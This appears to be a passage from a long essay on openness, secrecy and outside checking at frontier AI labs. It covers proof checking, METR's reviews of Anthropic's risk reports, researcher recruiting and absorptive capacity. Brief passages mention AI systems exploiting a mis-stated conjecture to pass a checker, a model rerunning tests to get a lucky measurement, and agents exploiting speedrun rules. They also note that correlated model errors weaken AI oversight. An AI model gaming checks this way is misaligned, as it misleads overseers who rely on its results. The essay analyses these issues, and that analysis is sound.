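People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The Jacobian conjecture covers only number systems in which repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. Suppose someone left that condition out when typing the conjecture into Lean. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the map x − x² has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere, but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. Lean would correctly accept this as a disproof of the statement as typed, but it would not disprove the real conjecture. An AI system rewarded for passing the checker could easily end up exploiting mistakes like this.

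Lean also checks trivial and famous theorems in the same way, so people have to work out why a result matters. Tao, for example, called his post on the counterexample a "digestion". A checker cannot determine who deserves credit either, which mathematicians disputed after OpenAI's 2026 result on the equations of fluid flow.

For claims of this kind, a lab's own AI and a proof checker can replace most outside criticism. They find the errors, and a valid proof will pass the checker on anyone's hardware. If the lab publishes the proof, outsiders also have a reason to believe the result, and publishing it reveals very little about how the lab trained its model. Hammersley points out that only a few researchers have the best models and the computing power to use them fully. Outsiders may therefore be able to check a discovery they could not have made.

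### Claims that can be measured

Most of a frontier lab's important claims are measurements rather than theorems. For example, a lab may claim that a new method trains a model faster, or that a change to the code does not break the product.

Anthropic tested how well Claude finds mistakes in the company's own code, and estimated that automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is better than it sounds, because all of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. But the test covers only bugs that caused visible trouble. Some of the worst bugs in research distort a result without crashing anything, and Claude's success rate on those could be quite different.

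Checking also has to keep up with the amount of work. In a passage in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic judged Claude's code to be roughly as good as its staff's. By then, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If serious bugs per line stayed constant and automatic review stopped a third of those that would otherwise have got through, each engineer would still let through about 5.3 times as many as in 2024.

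The true figure is probably lower, since more lines of code do not mean proportionally more research. But a lab that automates its research has far more to check, and its staff cannot check all of it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from Anthropic's August 2026 report that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews.

Mowshowitz also describes CoBench, an Anthropic test in which a model has to find the root causes of problems the company has already solved. The test leaves out problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. The score was 62.8%, which Mowshowitz considers remarkably high. Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. But CoBench starts from known problems, whereas a critic often has to notice a problem that nobody suspects.

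Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whether AI models could find 91 known errors in 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded, but a lab relying only on o3 to check these papers would have missed most of the serious errors and spent much of its time on false alarms.

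Later that year, in *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts examined 316 of the problems it reported and confirmed 263 (83%), most of them minor.

The two studies are hard to compare, because one tested whether AI could find known serious errors and the other counted how many of the problems AI reported were real. Together they suggest that by late 2025 AI was useful for proofreading, but its ability to find a flaw serious enough to invalidate a paper was much less certain. Models have improved a great deal since. Outside referees are not a very high standard for comparison, since they had let all of these mistakes through.

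A lab could run many AI reviewers instead of one, but this helps much less if they all overlook the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

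*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, and also that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Reviewers who share weaknesses can miss many more errors than independent ones. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 out of 100 errors. A second, independent reviewer with the same miss rate would leave only 4. If the second reviewer shares the first one's weaknesses and misses half of those 20, 10 remain. If a lab's AI writes the code, runs the experiment and reviews the result, the same weakness may be present at every stage. An outside critic is useful even if they are less skilled than the model, as long as they tend to make different mistakes. This advantage shrinks if they rely on the same model.

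AI can also do some of the work of repeating experiments. It can rerun a test fifty times overnight, which is usually enough to expose a lucky measurement, although Mythos Preview used repeated runs to get a lucky measurement. A lab will find it harder to test whether its result holds up elsewhere, because every run uses the lab's own code, hardware and benchmarks. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the AI agents' training speedups were timed correctly, but it took the competition's maintainer to decide that some of them exploited the rules or were unlikely to help with other models.

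A lab that never intends to share a method may only need it to work on the lab's own cluster. Outside replication is then worth much less to the lab, but everyone else still needs replication to decide whether to believe what the lab reports.

### What Anthropic said about its own speed

Some claims call for judgement, because experts can look at all the evidence and still disagree. Claims about how much AI has sped up a lab's research are an example. In 2026, METR twice reviewed what Anthropic said about this.

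METR found that a staff survey summary in Anthropic's February risk report had counted one missing answer as negative. An AI reviewer could have caught that error. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

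The August report covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled its research speed, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not think its research was moving twice as fast. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but did not rule out a speedup of more than twofold.

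The public wording, "less than two", was a fair summary of Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or METR's 1.97, which is almost at the company's own warning threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR's outside review changed how close Anthropic seemed to be to its own warning threshold, which nobody could have worked out from the published text.

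Better AI inside Anthropic would not have solved this problem. The company already had both versions, and a Claude model could have compared them in seconds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Such a review may improve the argument, but it gives a sceptical reader little extra reason to believe it, since Anthropic trained the reviewer and decides what to publish. METR's reading was credible because Anthropic did not control its conclusions.

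Outsiders also can't correct a company's figures by assuming that it exaggerates. In the spring, Redwood Research argued that Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure was probably too high if taken literally. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated the company's acceleration. A lab has commercial reasons to look fast, but if it has promised to act when progress doubles, it also has a reason to make its progress look less than doubled.

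### What the public could not check

In its main assessment, published on the same day as its review, METR examined Anthropic's data in much more depth, including forecasts of a future model's results. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published text.

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

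The redacted facts are the ones critics would need most. METR reported that nothing it saw was holding back Anthropic's progress, which would have serious consequences if true, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Cotra points out that its reasons are redacted too. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team did not fully agree. More readers might have found an interpretation the team had not considered.

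Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

The reason is plausible, at least for some of the material. A rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had overcome, and how, might save months. A growth rate alone would help it much less. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic chose the right material to redact, because they cannot see the redacted text.

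Automation makes this conflict worse. The more a lab's progress depends on how it uses AI in its own research, the more a detailed account of that research would help competitors catch up. Outsiders would need the same account to check whether the lab is close to a dangerous threshold. Secrecy therefore limits outside checking most where the public has the strongest reason to want it.

### Invited reviewers and uninvited readers

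An obvious compromise is confidential review, in which a lab shows its evidence to a few trusted people who publish a verdict but not the details. These reviewers can catch things that the public could not, such as a gap between a company's private estimate and its public one. They can also ask for missing data and question the people who collected it.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so the reviewers could see what the public version would leave out. METR thought its methods at the time would not have worked against a developer that was trying to game the review.

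Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. For the assessment published two weeks later, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is an improvement, because readers at least know when something is missing. But the earlier review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later one drew on far more sensitive data. As reviewers see more, they may be able to publish a smaller share of it.

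Invited reviewers also depend on the company's goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed all of this, which makes its account more credible, but it could not make Anthropic carry out the check.

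METR also used Anthropic's models in the assessment, mostly to analyse data, so its work was not entirely independent of the company's technology. If those models tend to misread a certain kind of evidence, Anthropic's staff and its outside reviewers could have made the same mistake. A second group of reviewers using another company's models would reduce this risk but not remove it, because different models make similar errors.

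Uninvited readers lack the access that invited experts have, but there are many more of them and the company does not choose them. Suppose an ordinary reader has a 1-in-200 chance of spotting a flaw in a report, and a carefully chosen expert has a 1-in-10 chance. Three invited experts would find it 27% of the time, and a thousand ordinary readers more than 99% of the time. If the flaw is in evidence that the company removed from the published report, the experts' chance is still 27%, but the readers have none. This example, with made-up numbers, illustrates why a few good reviewers and a large audience cannot replace each other.

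Tadepalli's objection that METR had not ruled out growth in research compute illustrates what a large audience adds. Nobody had asked him to review the assessment, and he saw the gap without confidential data. His objection remains unresolved because he needed that data to find out how large the gap was.

Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, compared the published part with Anthropic's safety policy. Both documents were public, so anyone could have made the same comparison. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI is the cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met both conditions.

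Outsiders can start this kind of work from a single published number. Kwa (2026) took Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code and used standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. The result depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Because the reasoning is public, readers can replace any assumption they doubt and see how the answer changes, which they cannot do with METR's finding that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

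Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, and no second person did. This is a sensible use of an AI reviewer, since it can find mistakes in algebra. It also shows that automation helps critics as well as labs. With a good model, one outsider can now check calculations that would once have taken a small team. Labs can therefore expect more thorough criticism than they would have had a few years ago, provided they publish the evidence critics need to check and not only their conclusions.

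## Recruiting and training researchers

A published paper helps the researcher who wrote it as well as the lab, because any future employer can read it. Researchers at a secretive lab have much less to show when they change jobs. A lab that allows publishing can therefore attract people it might not otherwise get, or pay them less. In a 2016 email to Musk, Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason to keep sharing OpenAI's science. How long recruitment remains a reason to publish depends on how many researchers a lab still needs and what else it can offer them.

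### What researchers will pay to publish

Comparing salaries across scientists hides how much pay they give up to publish, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and comparing each person's offers. Those that allowed publishing paid roughly 20% to 25% less than those that did not. The trade-off remained when he looked only at non-academic jobs, so low university salaries do not explain it.

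People vary widely around an average like this. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked about industry research jobs that either allowed or restricted publishing. Some scientists would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued it mainly as a way to get better jobs wanted less extra pay than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. More capable and better-trained scientists wanted more extra pay to give it up.

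Bostrom suggests that the wish to show off one's skill is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from a reputation. The survey supports the link to ability, but it also suggests that money can replace this motive fairly easily, since much of the point of a reputation is to earn more later. People who want others to use their findings are harder to persuade with money.

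### Papers as a way to find talent

Labs also use papers to decide whom to hire. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, to measure how much a single paper matters. ICLR makes rejected papers and referees' scores public, so the researchers could compare authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers had similar scores but were rejected.

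The sample covered about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. For comparison, about 11% of the PhD graduates in the wider data were joining one of these companies by 2020. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, which fits Bostrom's argument.

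A company can use this signal without publishing anything itself, as long as candidates have published before they apply. But hiring them reduces the supply of public research. Five years after a move, researchers who had joined one of the six companies were publishing about 57% less, relative to those who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year as a result. They caution that this estimate is too high if people publish more than usual just before a move in order to get hired.

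Automation may also weaken the signal. An accepted paper used to be good evidence that its author could design an experiment and make it work, but it is weaker evidence if AI agents did most of that. The ICLR authors submitted their papers before this was a serious possibility, so the effect could be smaller for today's students than the one measured.

### DeepSeek and Google DeepMind

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that openness helps with recruiting. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, that technical people find it very rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness earned DeepSeek respect and made people want to join. By his account, the team behind its V2 model consisted mostly of new graduates of top universities, fourth- and fifth-year doctoral students,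 and others a few years out of university.

Liang also gave other reasons for DeepSeek's appeal to researchers. Asked how the company could remain their first choice despite its low profile, he said that the best people want to work on the hardest problems. He also said that anyone on the team could use the company's training chips without approval. One founder's account isn't enough to establish how much openness contributed beyond these other attractions.

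Google DeepMind moved in the other direction, tightening its publication rules after years as a very open lab. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, researchers there told the Financial Times in 2025 that being unable to publish could kill a career, and some had left over it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind for Anthropic that March. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that joining Google Brain in 2018 had been a dream job because it was by far the best place to do research in an open environment, but that much had changed since then, above all Brain's merger into DeepMind.

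Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track about 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for every one who left. Its share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% over roughly the same period.

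Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash-heavy offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. The lab had also reorganised around its Gemini models. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and suddenly had to build products for Google.

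Where the leavers went suggests that secrecy was not the main reason they left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and both companies keep secret how they train their best models. Anthropic hired 22 people for every one it lost in 2025, the best ratio among the labs that Nolan compares. Anthropic does publish a lot of safety research, so someone like Carlini could work there and still publish. Researchers may care much more about whether they can publish their own work than whether their employer is generally open.

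### What labs can offer instead

Pay is the most obvious replacement for openness in recruiting researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to employment records. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted earnings needed to be in the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to a company wrote 65% fewer papers a year. They earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

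That 63% shows that many researchers will accept a job in which they publish much less, but it is not the price of giving up papers, because company jobs differ from university posts in many other ways. Offers have since gone far higher. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. The essay argues that strong institutions advance science more effectively than bets on individual stars. That may be right for science as a whole, but a lab trying to stay a few months ahead of its rivals has different aims.

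A rich lab can afford to pay for secrecy. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers who would each work for $1.5 million a year if they could publish, but want $2 million if they cannot. That 25% discount is at the upper end of Stern's range, though nobody has measured the figure for AI researchers. Secrecy then costs the lab $500 million a year, just over 1% of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its recent rate. A university or a small startup could not afford to pay researchers that much extra, so openness is a more useful recruiting tool for organisations with less money.

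Some researchers want computing power more than money. When the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined DeepMind, she said she needed the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to the technology outlet ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI has accelerated science and is hollowing out universities", 2026). Researchers who lack the resources to run an experiment have no results from it to publish, so access to compute can matter more to them than permission to publish.

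Automation gives researchers another reason to work at a lab, because they can use its unreleased AI models. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, write that lab employees use models months ahead of anything the public has. They cite OpenAI's figure that its median researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. A researcher who leaves such a lab loses access to these agents as well as a salary. As the unreleased models improve, the lab has less need to attract researchers by letting them publish.

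Labs can also make it harder for researchers to leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that keep some senior DeepMind staff, while still on full pay, from working for a rival for up to a year. As research speeds up, a year away puts a researcher further behind, so the same clause deters leaving more strongly.

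### Hiring as automation advances

As long as AI only assists people, it makes each researcher more productive, so a lab with enough compute has good reason to hire more of them. Anything that helps the lab recruit, including openness, therefore remains valuable.

Less obviously, directed automation can make good judgement more valuable. Suppose a researcher used to choose and run 10 experiments a year, of which one succeeded on average, while a colleague with better judgement had 1.5 successes from the same number. If AI agents now run the experiments and each person can choose 100 a year, the two researchers get 10 and 15 successes. The colleague's better judgement now produces five extra successes a year, up from half of one.

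But if the lab has only enough compute for 1,000 experiments a year, it now needs 10 people to choose them instead of 100. Replacing all of its average researchers with better ones would still add 50 successes a year, the same as before automation, but that gain now depends on a tenth as many people.

Openness is therefore an inefficient way to attract a few researchers, because a policy of publishing reveals the whole lab's work. A lab that needs only ten people can negotiate with each of them, offering more money, more compute or permission to publish a particular line of work, and keep everything else secret. The example also assumes that people remain better than AI at choosing experiments. Recent tests of AI's research judgement support that assumption for now, but this may change.

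Labs did not yet need fewer people by the summer of 2026. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI started from a much smaller base than DeepMind, but they were expanding quickly even as Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code and agents did several days' work for each OpenAI researcher. AI and human researchers still seem to be complements at these companies, perhaps because the labs have also been buying more compute.

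These growth rates cover several years, so they could hide a recent slowdown. They also include engineers the labs may have hired to serve more customers. A better measure would be how many researchers a lab hires for each additional unit of research compute, but the labs do not publish the figures needed.

Labs also still compete for unusual expertise. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the top prize in mathematics in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs. The economists' new work is meant for decision-makers in government and business, so publishing is part of the job. A lab can apparently publish in fields where it wants outsiders to read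 and believe its research, while keeping secret the work that improves its models.

Under full automation, an additional human researcher would add very little to a lab's progress, so openness would have almost no recruiting benefit. The lab would still need some people to oversee its systems and take responsibility for them, but it could attract that few with pay alone. The incentive to be open may weaken even before full automation arrives, because a reputation as an open employer takes years to build. A lab that expects to stop needing researchers by the end of 2027 has little reason to start building one now. If that forecast is wrong, the lab may find recruiting harder later.

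### Researchers' influence over their employers

Researchers who are hard to replace can also press a lab to change its policies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that a small group of elite researchers has gained unusual influence at OpenAI and other labs for this reason. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

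OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology. Public anger about AI and a series of safety incidents gave executives reasons to change course anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved. There are also limits to what a lab will tolerate. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack and that they answered the allegations in a public letter.

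None of the concessions that Curi describes reopened a lab's research. Employees have mostly used their leverage on safety and regulation. In an open letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that staff at DeepMind's London offices have objected to legally binding limits on what they can say publicly about AI. Their complaint concerns openness in public speech rather than in publishing methods.

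Researchers have this influence only as long as labs need them. Directed automation could strengthen it for a while, since each remaining researcher would be responsible for more of the lab's progress. Under full automation, a lab would lose very little if a researcher resigned. Researchers who want their employers to commit to publishing, or to let outsiders check their work, may therefore have more influence now than in a few years.

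### Training the next generation

Openness also produces new researchers. Students learn from published papers and code, and interns learn from the people they work with. Each lab benefits from the supply of trained people but cannot keep the whole benefit of training them. Suppose an internship costs a lab $100,000 and makes the intern worth $300,000 more to whichever employer hires them next. If the lab has a 20% chance of being that employer, its expected benefit is at most $60,000, so it loses at least $40,000 on average, even though the internship's value to the field is three times what the lab spends.

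In July 2026 the AI researcher Guohao Li contrasted interns working in Chinese labs with doctoral students who cannot get into American ones. The evidence for his claim is incomplete. Liang's description of the V2 team supports the part about Chinese labs, but only for one company, two years earlier. On the American side, Miserocchi and colleagues found that large companies were especially keen to recruit students and postdocs, but those researchers had submitted their papers by 2020, before the labs closed off their research. Checking the claim properly would require counting the interns at each lab and finding out what the lab lets them work on and publish.

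Building large models and making a career in AI have both become less common at American universities. According to ifanr, academic labs independently developed about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share who stayed in academia fell from 41.6% to 20%. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a similar shift in safety research toward companies and well-funded non-profits. Students can still learn from the professors who remain, but those professors have less first-hand experience of frontier systems to pass on.

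Automation could make the problem worse even inside the labs. Junior researchers have usually learned to judge experiments by running many of them and seeing which ones fail. AI agents now do much of that work. A lab may save money by giving a task to an agent instead of an intern, but it loses a chance to train someone who could later direct the agents. That loss will matter little if full automation arrives soon, but if AI remains poor at choosing research directions for another decade, all the labs could run short of people who are good at it.

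Governments and the public would need trained people even if AI research were automated. Chandar and Frazier warn that as professors and students leave for the labs, society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. A regulator that wants to question a company's safety claims, for example, needs staff who understand the technology and do not work for the company. Automation may remove the labs' own reason to help train such people.

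## Understanding and using other people's research

Anyone can read a published paper, but to use it, someone has to notice that it matters, understand it, get the method running and fit it into what the organisation already does. Companies used to need experienced researchers for this, which gave them a reason to do their own research even when they could have waited for others to publish. AI systems can now do much of the reading and reproducing. This changes both what a lab gains from other people's published research and what it gives away by publishing its own.

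### Why companies had to do research to use research

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company's ability to use outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows. In one of their examples, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who were learning to program for the first time. Companies acquire this kind of background largely as a by-product of their own research, so doing research helps them understand other people's findings as well as produce new ones.

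A company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may never get back in, an outcome Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout." It can no longer tell which new developments are important, so it sees no reason to invest, and each development it misses makes the next one harder to follow.

They had set out the argument as a formal model a year earlier:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T).

Here z is the useful knowledge a company gains, and M is what it gains from its own research. Each Mⱼ is the research of another company, and Σ adds these together. θ is the share of that research that leaks out, through papers or in other ways. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university and government research. γ is the company's absorptive capacity, the fraction of all this available knowledge that it can use. Both θ and γ lie between 0 and 1.

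In the model, a company's absorptive capacity, γ, rises as the company does more research of its own. It is lower when outside knowledge is hard to learn, for example because it is complex, poorly written down or not aimed at the company's needs. The company's own research matters most to γ in those conditions. If anyone could use outside knowledge without special expertise, the company's own research would add nothing to γ.

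Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory using research spending from 1975 to 1977 by 1,719 business units of American manufacturing companies. If companies do research partly to understand other people's, they should spend more where outside knowledge is useful but hard to absorb. Spending rose more with the relevance of basic science than with the relevance of applied science. Basic science is presumably harder to absorb because university researchers seldom aim it at a company's needs. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies also spent more on research where more of it leaked to competitors, although economists usually expected leaks to discourage spending. The evidence is indirect because the data didn't measure how hard the knowledge was to learn.

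### What happens when AI does the reading

Suppose five labs each produce 100 units of research. Half of it leaks, public science supplies another 100 units, and each lab can use 30% of what is available. Each lab's knowledge is then

100 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 400 + 100) = 190.

If AI systems that read and reproduce papers raise γ to 0.9, the total rises to 370. Now suppose the other labs stop publishing, so that only 5% of their research leaks, and half of public science also becomes inaccessible. The total falls to 163, which is less than the lab had before it got the AI.

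| Share of available knowledge the lab can use | Others open (θ = 0.5, T = 100) | Others closed (θ = 0.05, T = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 190 | 121 |
| 90% | 370 | 163 |

If others stop sharing their research, the lab loses 69 units when it reads that research badly and 207 when it reads it well. By improving the lab's reading, AI therefore makes other people's openness three times as valuable to the lab. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

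The lab's publishing enters its rivals' equations, not its own, and AI raises their γ too. Publishing half of its research gave each rival 15 usable units before AI and gives each 45 afterwards. AI therefore shortens the head start that Bostrom thought originators would keep after publishing. Cohen and Levinthal similarly argued that research stays more private when learning is hard, because competitors struggle to use what leaks.

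Each lab therefore has a reason to close its research, whatever the others do. If only one lab closes, it keeps its 370 units and each rival loses about 40. If all five close, each ends up with 208, even with public science unchanged. A lab can benefit greatly from open research without contributing to it, as long as enough other people keep publishing.

### Publishing as the price of conversation

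Cohen and Levinthal's model explains why a company would do research, but not why it would publish any. One reason to publish is to gain access to what other scientists know but have not written down. In 1990 the economist Nathan Rosenberg described basic research as a company's ticket of admission to an information network. Diana Hicks, who studies science policy, argued in 1995 that company papers also advertise unpublished knowledge, showing other scientists that the company's researchers have something worth trading for. A researcher with something to offer is more likely to get a useful answer when asking a colleague elsewhere why a method keeps failing.

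AI reduces the need for some of these conversations. An agent that can run a method fifty times may find out why it fails. But it has to use compute to learn what a colleague could have explained in five minutes, so the conversation is still worth having when experiments need a lot of it.

A lab can also hire the colleague. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that hiring could fully replace a company's own absorptive capacity, because new technical staff take a long time to become useful. Much of what they need to know is specific to the company and unwritten. That delay is probably shorter at a lab where a newcomer can question an AI system that has read all the code and internal documents. If so, labs can gain more from hiring a rival's researchers than companies could in 1990, and they have less need to stay on good terms with the researchers who don't move.

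### How well AI can reproduce a paper

A γ of 0.9 is optimistic, but less far-fetched than it was in early 2025. That April, OpenAI released PaperBench, a test in which AI agents had to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers and write all the code themselves. The best agent scored 21% on average, and researchers with doctoral training did better on the papers they tried.

In CORE-Bench, a test from Princeton University, an AI agent is given a paper's code and data and must get the code running and report the results. In December 2025 its creators declared it solved, after an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%. The high score partly reflects better models, but having the code also makes the task much easier. A lab that publishes code alongside its papers therefore gives away much more than one that publishes papers alone.

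AI can also extend published work very quickly. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts by people involved in a dispute over an AI-generated proof, includes a timeline of one such case by the mathematician Terence Tao. On 31 August 2026, the mathematician Stadlmann released a preprint with a new theorem about prime numbers and used it to reduce a well-known bound on the gaps between primes from 246 to 240. Within four days, AI companies were competing to announce their own improvements.

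Papers still leave out much of what their authors learned. They rarely list the approaches that failed, and they omit habits that experienced researchers no longer notice, such as knowing which warning signs to ignore. Cohen and Levinthal expected this kind of knowledge to be the hardest to absorb. Better reading doesn't help, because the knowledge isn't written down. An AI system can rediscover some of it by experiment, but if the authors tried twenty variants and reported one, a lab that wants to adapt the method may have to repeat many of the other nineteen. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so papers can omit more than they report.

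### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The question of whether outsiders will keep sharing their work became pressing in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. One accepted way to settle the problem is to find a smooth outside force under which this happens. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed a promising approach of this kind.

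Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, had spent most of a year extending that approach. They worked together in a personal capacity and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily. On 15 August they succeeded for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They had not yet published when a rumour spread that Anthropic had solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

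According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. It had just begun training a much stronger model, and set groups of AI agents to work on every Millennium problem that was still open. It gave some groups versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that would lead to a proof, and gave others versions that would lead to a disproof. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. After about 100 of them solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force.

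OpenAI says it then contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge because it believed they had solved the same problem. It offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise that theirs came first.

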